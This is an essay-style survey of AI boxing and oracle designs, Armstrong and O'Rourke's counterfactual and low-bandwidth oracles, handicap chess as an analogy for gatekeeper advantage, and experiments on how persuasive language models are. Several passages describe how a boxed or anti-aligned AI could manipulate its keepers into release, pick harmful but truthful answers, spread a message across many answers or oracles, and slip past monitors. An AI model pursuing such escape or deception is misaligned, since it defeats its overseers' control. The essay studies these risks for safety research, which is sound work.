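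In 2012 Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* to 26 commentaries on his paper. One was by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who traced the problem back to 1973 work in computer security on confining programs and held that people should never release the AI, even if they had reason to believe it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He thought somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI above the human level sooner or later, and that it had better be benign. On this view, people build the box to open it at the right time, and keeping a trustworthy AI inside forever would let whoever built the next one release theirs first. The argument fails if the keepers have misjudged their AI, and they would be judging it while afraid of losing a race.

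### The dilemma in steps

The difficulty that Brown raised in 1998, and that Reynolds and Chalmers met again, can be set out as a short argument:

1. A boxed AI is useful only if something that comes out of the box changes what people know or do.
2. Any such change is an influence of the AI on the world outside.
3. An AI that prefers some outcomes to others, and can predict how people will respond, can choose what it sends out for the sake of that influence.
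4. So people can have a box that lets nothing out, which is pointless, or a box that lets answers out and lets influence out with them.

The first two steps are true almost by definition. Together they establish that a useful AI must have some influence, but not how large that influence must be or where it leads. It could be as small as a temperature forecast that affects whether the AI's keepers carry a coat.

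Chalmers described something close to a middle case in his 2012 reply. He imagined superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulations running unobserved and collect statistics at the end. He thought these would be much less likely to leak than watched simulations. The statistics are still output, but they are fairly safe because the experimenters decide in advance what to measure and nobody inside the simulations knows about it.

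The third step is the one designers have some control over. They can try to build an AI that has no preferences about how its answers affect the world, or they can limit it to so few possible answers that acting on such preferences would achieve little.

### Oracles

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a boxed AI that people could still use. This Oracle AI, as they called it, acts in the world only by answering questions. They expected it to be safer than an AI that is free to act. A free agent with flawed goals can pursue them directly, while an oracle with the same goals needs people to read its answers, believe them and act on them, and the people can stop at any of these points.

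They still did not think an oracle was safe. An oracle with flawed goals can choose its answers for their effect on the reader, and may bring about its release without asking for it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a related paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, adds two dangers that don't depend on the oracle's goals. The owners might use a perfectly honest oracle for selfish or destructive ends, and some answers might be dangerous in themselves.

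Yudkowsky argued that even an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, needs goals in order to decide how to think. It has to plan what to find out, pick one answer from all the possible ones and, if it is to become very intelligent, improve its own code. His argument, which the reading group reprinted in *Superintelligence 15*, was a reply to the common hope of avoiding the problem of goals by building an oracle that has none. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice pursuing a goal, because the work happens in the background, in their brain and in a well-made watch.

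The reply is a convincing argument that thinking must aim at something, but it doesn't follow that the AI must care about the world beyond the question. An AI could work hard to give an accurate answer and be indifferent to what happens afterwards. Whether anyone can build such an AI is a separate question.

Bostrom's 2014 book compared the oracle with two other kinds of AI. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue long-range aims. Bostrom thought all three could ultimately achieve more or less the same things, since an oracle can supply the plans for a machine that a genie would have built. He therefore thought their order of safety was less obvious than it seems. An oracle also gives a great deal of power to whoever asks the questions.

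Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an AI into those that limit what it can do and those that shape its goals. According to the notes in *Superintelligence 13*, he thought it difficult to limit an AI's abilities by the right amount, so that it remains useful but cannot improve itself out of its keepers' control. He regarded confinement as a temporary supplement to good goals, useful while developers test an AI or in case they have made a mistake. Unless people intend to keep the AI boxed forever, they will eventually depend on its goals.

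### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned these concerns into a small mathematical model. They assumed that the hardware was perfect and that the AI could affect the world only through its answers. For the worst case, they also assumed that the AI was arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually get it released, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle picks the output that frees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two ways to change that choice.

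They called one of them the counterfactual oracle. Suppose people want to know a number *F*, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives the answer *o*. Usually the keepers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. But occasionally, at random, an "erasure" takes place. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits three months, compares it with the real price and pays the reward. The rule is

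*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle expects the highest score when it reports its true average expectation of *F*. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². If the price is equally likely to end at 10 or 20, an answer of 15 has an expected penalty of 25, while an answer of 10 or 20 has an expected penalty of 50.

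If people read an answer, its reward is fixed at zero, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. If nobody reads it, the system scores it as a forecast, and a manipulative answer scores worse than an honest one. The oracle therefore does best by always honestly forecasting what will happen if nobody sees its answer. This holds whether one answer in ten is erased or one in a thousand, though an oracle that learns from its scores will learn more slowly if erasures are rare.

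Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased, but not when people could read them, because reading them changed the profits.

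The design prevents the oracle from being rewarded for self-fulfilling predictions. Under the same formula, a prediction of 10.5 for that company would have come exactly true, since 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to predict 10.5, and would achieve a perfect record by raising the company's profit by three-quarters. Anyone who judged oracles by their record would prefer this one to one that doesn't try to influence events.

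A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if no one saw its forecast, which can be useful when people want to prevent the outcome. If the question is how many people an epidemic will kill, the oracle predicts the deaths that would occur without its warning, and readers can then try to reduce that number. It is less useful to an investor who wants to know what a price will be after everyone has seen the forecast.

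The design's safety depends on several conditions. The oracle must have no influence over when erasures happen, and it must optimize only for the reward for the current question. The automatic scorer must be immune to manipulation, because it reads every erased answer. And after an erasure, nobody may put the same question to another oracle. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its forecast may take account of how people will react to the second one's answer, and the advantage of the design is lost. Keepers must therefore sometimes go without an answer, perhaps in an emergency, and resist the temptation to ask again even though it would be easy.

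### An oracle with a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its keepers have drawn up, none of which could lead to its escape. People read the answer and act on it, and the oracle is scored against what then happens. If the list names *n* companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, the reward is

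*R* = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1),

where *r* is the rank that the chosen company reaches. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best, 0.5 for naming the third and 0 for naming the worst.

This design depends less on the oracle's goals. Even if the oracle has a strong goal of escaping, the answer that would free it isn't on the short list it must choose from. The counterfactual oracle is safe only if the reward rule accurately describes its goals, so Bostrom would have classed it as a way of shaping motives. If developers aimed for an oracle that pursues its score and got one that pursues something else, the argument from the scoring rule would no longer apply, but the short list would still limit the oracle's answers.

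An oracle that answers more than one question can again have goals beyond its current answer. If it cares about its total reward, it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Each question therefore has to be a separate episode, with its reward settled before the next one begins. Using several oracles at once poses a similar risk. Two of them could each supply half of a message that neither could send alone, unless people can check the first half before asking for the second.

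Because people always read the answer, the low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own predictions come true. For example, investors may buy a share just because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommended questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it, and warned most strongly against questions where naming an unlikely result makes it likely.

### What ten answers can carry

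An oracle that gives one yes-or-no answer can send two different messages, and each further answer doubles that number, so ten answers allow at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the oracle may also decline to answer, it has three options each time, and ten responses allow up to 59,049 messages. Ten characters of free text, using only letters and spaces, allow about 206 trillion.

Ten yes-or-no answers cannot contain a computer program, a machine design or a long argument addressed to the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could in principle go through all 1,024 possible sets of answers beforehand and consider what to do in each case. Thirty answers would allow over a billion sets, too many for anyone to go through. The total number of answers matters more than the number in any one session. An oracle that answers ten questions a day for a year gives 3,650 answers, enough to encode a text of more than 700 letters.

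But the limit applies only to the message. Suppose the keepers list 1,024 drugs and ask for one that cures a disease, and eight of them do. The oracle can truthfully name any of the eight. If one of them will have an effect in twenty years that the oracle wants and its keepers don't, the oracle can choose that one. Scoring the oracle on the whole outcome, including side effects, would reduce this freedom, but only for effects that appear before the score is settled.

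Even a one-bit answer can have large consequences, because it can tell a government whether to go ahead with a project that will affect millions of people. The keepers can prevent the worst outcomes by asking only questions to which every possible answer would be acceptable, even if the oracle chose it out of malice. This rule excludes many of the questions that people would most like to ask.

### Too safe to matter?

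The usual complaint about oracles of this kind is that by the time they are safe, they can't do anything important. The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose among ideas that people have already had, so it can't supply the new programs and machines that Brown's corporation would have wanted. The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but only to questions that an automatic system can score. Asking it whether a treatment works is useful only if someone actually tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs.

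These oracles could still be useful. If exactly one of 1,024 drugs works, testing them in random order takes about 512 trials on average to find it, but a reliable oracle could identify it in a ten-bit answer, so people would need only one trial. Where each trial takes years, those ten bits could be worth more than most research programmes. Armstrong and O'Rourke also found a way to ask questions whose answers are hard to score, such as which research project deserves money. People fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out, even if they judge that subjectively. A boxed AI might help with research in this way.

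The complaint is stronger when applied to competition. The counterfactual oracle is usually quick, because its keepers can read each answer at once and start another oracle on the next question. They have to wait only when there is an erasure. The low-bandwidth oracle is slow, because it gets no reward until the share price is known or the clinical trial is finished, and it isn't always allowed to take another question before then. *Superintelligence 15* raises the same concern about human oversight generally, which may cost too much for closely watched AIs to compete with autonomous ones, especially if it mainly prevents disasters that are unlikely anyway. Chalmers had made a similar point in his 2012 reply about a proposed "AI Nanny", which would stop other people from building dangerous AIs. It would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent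 ordinary AI would probably exist by the time it was ready. A laboratory with a low-bandwidth oracle could fall behind in the same way, getting one well-chosen drug a year while its rival's AI designs new ones.

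## Handicap chess as a test of advantage against intelligence

A human played the AI in every game of the AI-box experiment, so none of those games shows how a person fares against an opponent far above the human level. Chess engines have been that strong for about twenty years. Chess players already had a way to make an uneven match worth playing, called giving odds, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. People impose this handicap on the stronger side, just as they box an AI to leave it no exit except the gatekeeper. In chess, they can set the handicap exactly and count how often the human wins.

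Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points in eleven games, with a draw counting as half a point. Masters have ratings of about 2200, and a grandmaster needs at least 2500.

### An amateur against Stockfish

An amateur rated about 1100 tested how large a handicap it would take to beat Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. Without a handicap, the rating formula gives the amateur one chance in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won the first three games and lost only one of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before the amateur drew a game, and the amateur's first win took roughly 30 more games. When Stockfish started without a knight, the amateur lost every game.

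The amateur tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, where a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30 percent more. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, or 50 percent more, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook is harder to use because it sits in a corner for much of the game. By the time the amateur brought it into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

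The amateur was responding to a common comparison, that humanity would lose to a hostile AI as a beginner loses to a grandmaster. The amateur concluded that some imbalances of resources are too great for any intelligence to overcome. This is true, but it was clear without an experiment, since no one can win a chess game with only a king. The games are more useful for showing how large an advantage one player needed to beat one engine, and that amount changed greatly with a different engine.

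### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish looks for the best move against an opponent who will reply perfectly. Against such an opponent, a side that starts without its queen will lose whatever it plays, so Stockfish's search does little to favor the moves that a human would find hardest to answer. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, originally had the same weakness, but its developers later trained special versions for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that in the training games, an earlier version of Leela played a knight down against an engine that emulates strong human play.

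Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the engine's strength without its queen between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time the players had. The amateur's rating for games of moderate length on Lichess, the website where Leela plays, was 1600, which is 400 points below the bottom of that range. The amateur could therefore expect to score about one point in eleven games, despite having the same extra queen that was enough to win nearly every game against Stockfish. Unlimited thinking time would improve this somewhat. Still, the value of a fixed advantage evidently depends on how much the machine knows about the kind of opponent it faces, and a boxed AI that had read widely would know a lot about people.

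Some of Leela's success at odds chess has nothing to do with human psychology. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), a forum user attributed that success to tricky moves that work on humans but probably not on other engines. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds engines on his home computers, disagreed. He argued that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. In his tests, giving odds to a human rated 2500 was much like giving them to a program of equal strength. A gatekeeper with no emotional weaknesses could therefore still lose to an opponent who sees further ahead.

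### Grandmasters with an extra piece

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches at knight odds that show the effect of the special training most clearly. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara easily beat a version without that training. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, lost heavily to a version with it. All six of Liang's losses came in the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move. He won one and drew three of the four slower games.

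In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion whose rating had fallen to 2473, won a match against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without one of its knights. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. In the same week Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine games at the same odds with three minutes plus two seconds a move and won none. Both results appear in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The extra thinking time evidently mattered more than the large gap in ability between the two men, even though Leela's operators raised a limit on how far it could search after Benjamin's first three games. He had won two of those and drawn one, but scored only two points from the remaining five. Kaufman thought the drop might be a coincidence, but keepers have the same control over a boxed AI if they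 can decide how much computing power it gets.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in November 2025, 17 players with an average rating of 2166 played Leela with an extra rook and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. They won five of 31 games. According to Stockfish's analysis, every winner played with at least 97 percent accuracy, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

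The most recent contest, at odds of a queen for a knight, ended in March 2026. Leela's operators offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that several grandmasters and nine international masters, the rank below grandmaster, failed before Jeffery Xiong, also a grandmaster, succeeded. The operators then announced a similar contest in which Leela would play without either knight.

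| Date | Human | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Score, human first | Games the human did not lose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | 3 min + 2 s, and slower | 7–3 | 8 of 10 | Leela Chess Zero |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 3–15 | 4 of 18 | Marcogio9 |
| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | 3 min + 2 s, and slower | 4.5–9.5 | 8 of 14 | Leela Chess Zero |
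| January 2025 | Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4.5–3.5 | 7 of 8 | Blass |
| January 2025 | Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0.5–8.5 | 1 of 9 | Blass |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | Leading one-minute players | Queen | 1 min | 83–363 | 108 of 446 | Blass |
| By mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 2–14 | – | Kaufman |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 | 7 of 14 | Kaufman |
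| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 | 13 of 31 | Leela Chess Zero |
| March 2026 | Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 | – | Leela Chess Zero |

Nearly all these figures come from people who build or run the engines and want them to do well. But unlike the AI-box transcripts, most of the games are public, so anyone can replay them.

The results support the amateur's general claim. Xiong won with a large enough advantage, and Benjamin won with a smaller one and more time. Stronger players also need less help. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated from the Jerusalem games that in long games, a rook makes an even match for a human rated about 2400, and a knight for one rated about 2600. At rook odds, playing long games instead of blitz seemed to be worth about 600 rating points to the human. The engine's developers had earlier estimated that each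 point of missing material lowers Leela's rating by about 70 points. If both estimates are roughly right, the extra time is worth more than eight points of material, nearly as much as a queen. The comparison is crude because different people played the fast and slow games, but it suggests that a pause before the gatekeeper acts could be a large advantage.

However, people are poor at guessing how large an advantage they need. Nakamura expected the extra rook to make more difference than it did, and for decades a master with an extra rook and plenty of time seemed an obvious favourite against any machine. The necessary advantage also grows as engines improve. Kaufman reports in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that a new network gained about 100 rating points on average at odds such as two knights, at least against programs that imitate humans. Keepers who had shown that their precautions were enough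 for one AI would have to test them again for its successor.

### From the board to the box

Nobody knows how to convert control of the only exit into an equivalent advantage in chess pieces. The amateur admitted that the experiment provides very little evidence about what would correspond to a queen in a struggle with an AI. Some advantages are also worth little to people who don't know how to use them. One grandmaster estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece anyway. An untrained gatekeeper may likewise gain little from being able to refuse to let the AI out.

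Chess also has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole position. Leela cannot persuade its opponent to give back the missing rook, whereas a boxed AI may discuss its release solely to persuade its keepers to give up their advantage. The AI may know facts that the gatekeeper doesn't, and the gatekeeper may not notice that a conversation about something else is part of the contest. These differences make a conversation harder for the human than a comparable chess game.

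Unlike chess players, keepers can change the game to allow fewer moves. A competent child can draw at noughts and crosses against any intelligence, because the game has too few moves for extra cleverness to help. The amateur's exchanges simplified the board in the same way, and the odds versions of Leela are harder to beat partly because they avoid exchanges. An AI cannot stop its keepers from restricting it to a short list of answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed, but this limits only what it can say, not the consequences of people acting on its answer.

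In handicap chess, only the human learns from repeated play, because Leela does not study its opponent between games. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and he said that many earlier one-minute games against Leela without its queen had helped him. A boxed AI might also learn, and could come to each conversation with a better idea of what this particular gatekeeper finds convincing. The odds engines improved greatly just from practice against a model of strong players in general, which suggests that learning about a specific gatekeeper could matter a lot. Keepers could limit the problem by restarting the AI from the same saved copy each time, but it would then remember nothing from earlier conversations.

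Most of the chess players were trying to win, but a gatekeeper only has to refuse. That is closer to playing for a draw, which is much easier. Players in the 2026 contest found that Leela would usually allow a draw by repetition while it was still far behind, though draws did little to help anyone trying to win the prize. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report on the Benjamin match, Benjamin chose to repeat moves in the sixth and seventh games, although he was ahead, to protect his lead. If a draw counts as keeping the box shut, Benjamin succeeded in seven games of eight and Liang in eight of 14, even though Liang lost his match. However, unlike a chess game, which ends when the same position has occurred three times, a conversation with the AI can continue after three refusals unless the keepers make a rule to end it.

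Even these better results are alarming when applied to a gatekeeper. Benjamin won his match despite losing the fifth game, Xiong could lose many games and still win the prize, and the amateur lost dozens before first winning at rook odds. A gatekeeper who released a hostile superintelligence in the fifth conversation might not get a sixth, so the relevant measure is the chance of never losing. The players in Jerusalem avoided defeat in 13 of 31 games with an extra rook, which is too unreliable for a gatekeeper.

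### Advice from an engine that may want its user to lose

A human in an odds match knows that the machine is an opponent, but someone who consults an oracle may not know whether it is on their side. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed an experiment on this problem in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. The colleagues included Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written on the risks of AI, and Stuart Armstrong, whose work on oracles is described above.

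A player, called the advisee, faces an opponent of about equal strength. Before each move, the advisee receives advice from an oracle that plays far better than either of them. The oracle is chosen at random at the start of the game and is either friendly, which means it tries to help the advisee win, or anti-aligned, which means it tries to make the advisee lose. The advisee knows the probability of each but not which kind is giving the advice.

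Let *p* be the probability that the oracle is friendly. Suppose the advisee wins 50 percent of its games alone, 90 percent if it always follows a friendly oracle, and 10 percent if it always follows an anti-aligned one. An advisee that always obeys the oracle then wins 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of its games, which is more than half only if *p* is above 50 percent. Miller and colleagues would set *p* low enough that always ignoring the oracle is better than always obeying it. At 40 percent, for example, an advisee that always obeys wins 42 percent of its games. An advisee that wins more than half must be benefiting from advice it cannot trust.

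The experimenters would first train AIs in all four roles over millions of games. They would train the opponent separately, so that it did not adapt to the existence of oracles. The advisee would choose a move before seeing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to one that the oracle suggested, which would show whether the advice influenced it. The experimenters would also have to watch for advisees in hopeless positions, because a player who is sure to lose has no reason to reject any advice.

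The main result would be the value of *p* below which the advisee stops listening to the oracle altogether. A threshold of 40 percent would be worse news for people who hope to use a superintelligent oracle than a threshold of 20 percent. The experimenters could also vary the set-up to test whether it helps to let the oracle give reasons, to let the advisee ask questions, or to have a friendly and an anti-aligned oracle debate in front of the advisee. If advisees did best by following only the advice they could understand, understanding an oracle's advice might be the key to using it safely.

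Humans could take the advisee's place once the oracles existed. An anti-aligned oracle would have to suggest moves that look good to a person but turn out badly a few moves later. If it suggested obvious blunders, the advisee would stop listening, and if it built up too much trust with good moves, the advisee might win without further help. A friendly oracle would have trouble too, because the best moves sometimes look bizarre to humans and an anti-aligned oracle can repeat anything the friendly one says. Leela's developers have since shown that an engine can learn to exploit the mistakes of strong players, which is much of what an anti-aligned oracle would need, though they were not trying to build deceptive advisers.

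The experiment would leave out two of the hardest features of the real problem. First, the advisee soon learns the result of bad chess advice, but bad advice about a drug or a machine might do its harm years later. Second, the advisee is told *p*, which real keepers would have to estimate. They could use a rule such as "ignore the oracle if it is less than 40 percent likely to be friendly" only if they could estimate that likelihood, and a hostile AI would have a strong incentive to make them overestimate it. Miller and colleagues considered oracles only moderately promising and likely to work for a short period at best, but worth studying because the stakes are enormous and aligning an AI's goals with human values looks so difficult.

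## How well AI systems persuade people

The AI-box role-plays did not show how far persuasion can improve beyond the best human level. Since 2025, researchers have run controlled experiments in which large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compete with humans to persuade thousands of listeners. Although the models are not superintelligent and the listeners were not guarding anything, the experiments measure how much an AI can change what people think and do in a short conversation, and some measure how long the change lasts.

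### Paid persuaders, paid listeners

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Some answered its ten two-choice questions alone. Others discussed each question by text with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so quiz takers had a financial reason to resist bad arguments. They knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

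Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time and the answer a paid human persuader argued for 59.9 percent of the time. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. These last two figures overstate the persuaders' influence, because people who took the quiz alone got about 30 percent of the questions wrong. Claude's deception lowered accuracy from 70.2 to 55.1 percent, about twice the drop from human deception, which lowered it to 62.4 percent. People still gave more right answers than wrong ones when Claude tried to deceive them.

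Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced the result in *Import AI 414* under the heading "Superpersuasion is here". That phrase is too strong for Claude's lead of 7.6 percentage points over ordinary members of the public. The lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about a point with each further question, mainly because listeners grew more resistant when Claude argued for wrong answers. The human persuaders' success did not change.

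In a second experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly better than the human persuaders overall, but it was when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because it reuses the human persuaders from the first experiment. Other studies have also found no significant advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models match or beat human communicators in some studies but not in others, and finds that the circumstances of each study explain much of the difference.

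### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first three experiments, participants in the United Kingdom rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically spent about 14 minutes in a text conversation with someone arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

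Randomly chosen members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 6.9, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. After eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and reviewed their earlier conversations, 43 of the debaters returned and were still 4.1 points behind.

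The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. The difference between this restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Gatekeepers control the channel and could impose the same limits on a boxed AI. If that AI were no more capable than these models, it would then be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

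In a fourth experiment, each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for that charity for seven years, increased the average donation by nearly 7 pence compared with the neutral conversation. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again. Among those who re-rated the policies, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to too little to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

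### From opinions to acts

Changing a gatekeeper's opinion may not be enough to make them open the box. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

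Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much the AI changed people's opinions and how much it increased signing. An AI's record of winning arguments may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can get a gatekeeper to act. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause. This is reassuring if the gatekeeper is firmly against release, but not if they privately think the AI deserves its freedom.

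Transcripts may also be a poor guide to whether an AI is persuading its gatekeeper. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health, though the effects varied by subject and country. How often it behaved manipulatively did not consistently predict how often it succeeded, so a supervisor who counts the manipulative passages in a gatekeeper's conversations could miss the dangerous conversations.

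### Listeners on their guard

Most of these listeners had no reason to be suspicious, whereas a gatekeeper would know that the AI might want to get out. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested how much a warning helps. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short warning before a political conversation with an AI. It said that an AI may have motives other than accuracy and that people can instruct it to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48 percent (95 percent interval, 37 to 60). Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference.

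The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the participants gave their views immediately after the conversation. If the result holds, a warning that takes under a minute to read removes about half the effect, which makes proper training for gatekeepers look worthwhile. But the other half remained even though people had just read that the AI might be manipulating them.

Warnings reduced persuasion much less among shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 61.2 percent of participants chose a sponsored product after talking to an AI that promoted it, compared with 22.4 percent of those who used a search page. When the researchers labelled the sponsored products and told participants to expect promotion, 55.5 percent still chose one, so the warning removed only about a seventh of the AI's advantage over the search page. Shoppers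 may not mind being sold something, so the two results together suggest that warnings work best on people who have a reason to resist.

Payment is one such reason, but it does not seem to be enough. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers lost money whenever Claude misled them. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), listeners earned a dollar for choosing the policy that was best for them, while a persuader tried to move them to a different one. The persuader was either an AI or a person who earned a dollar for each success. The human persuaders' bonuses averaged 55 cents and the listeners' averaged 9 cents. The small experiment had 184 usable games, and it had no unpaid listeners for comparison, so it can't show whether payment helped.

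None of these experiments recruited people who had committed beforehand to refusing one particular act. Hal Finney questioned the first role-plays because nobody knew how committed the gatekeepers were, and his doubt also applies to the controlled studies.

| Source | Listeners | Task | Comparison | Effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 888 quiz takers | Choose an answer (Claude) | Paid human persuaders | 7.6 points more compliance | – |
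| Liu and colleagues | – | Choose an answer (DeepSeek) | The same human persuaders | No significant difference overall | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 4,055 in three experiments | Rate a policy | Elite debaters | AI ahead by 4.6 points | AI ahead of all human persuaders by 1.5 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | As above | Rate a policy, AI restricted to human speed and length | Coached debaters | No difference | – |
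| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2,888 | Donate from a £1 bonus | Professional canvassers | AI ahead by about 15 pence | Not detectable after 4.5 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | 14,779 in two experiments | Sign a petition | Neutral AI conversation | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signatures | – |
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 | Rate a political view after a warning | No warning | 48 percent less change | – |
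| Salvi and colleagues | – | Choose a product after a warning | No warning | 55.5 against 61.2 percent chose a sponsored one | – |

### An average and a single keeper

Most of these figures are averages over many people, but a box may depend on one person. Suppose 100 gatekeepers rate their support for releasing an AI on a scale from 0 to 100, and a conversation with it raises their average rating from 0 to 13, about as much as the AI systems raised agreement with a policy. That average could mean that every gatekeeper moved to 13, so all of them are still strongly opposed and the box stays shut. It could also mean that 13 gatekeepers became completely convinced and would open the box, while the other 87 did not move at all.

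Many listeners in the policy experiments changed sides. Of those who opposed a proposal beforehand, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who had talked to the various groups of human persuaders. But changing sides had no consequences for them, and someone who started just below the midpoint could cross it with a small shift in opinion. The acts in the other experiments also required little sacrifice. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors were giving away money that the researchers had just handed them. By contrast, a gatekeeper who opens the box breaks an explicit rule, probably loses a job and, if the warnings about superintelligence are right, risks a catastrophe.

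The AI in these experiments also had fewer advantages than a boxed AI would have. It usually had 15 minutes or less with a stranger, and it could not offer a real cure or fortune.

### Months of contact

A gatekeeper might talk to the same AI every day for months. Claude's influence declined during the quiz, which Clark took as a sign that people may become desensitised to AI persuasion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that desensitisation depends on whether people learn when the AI has misled them. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

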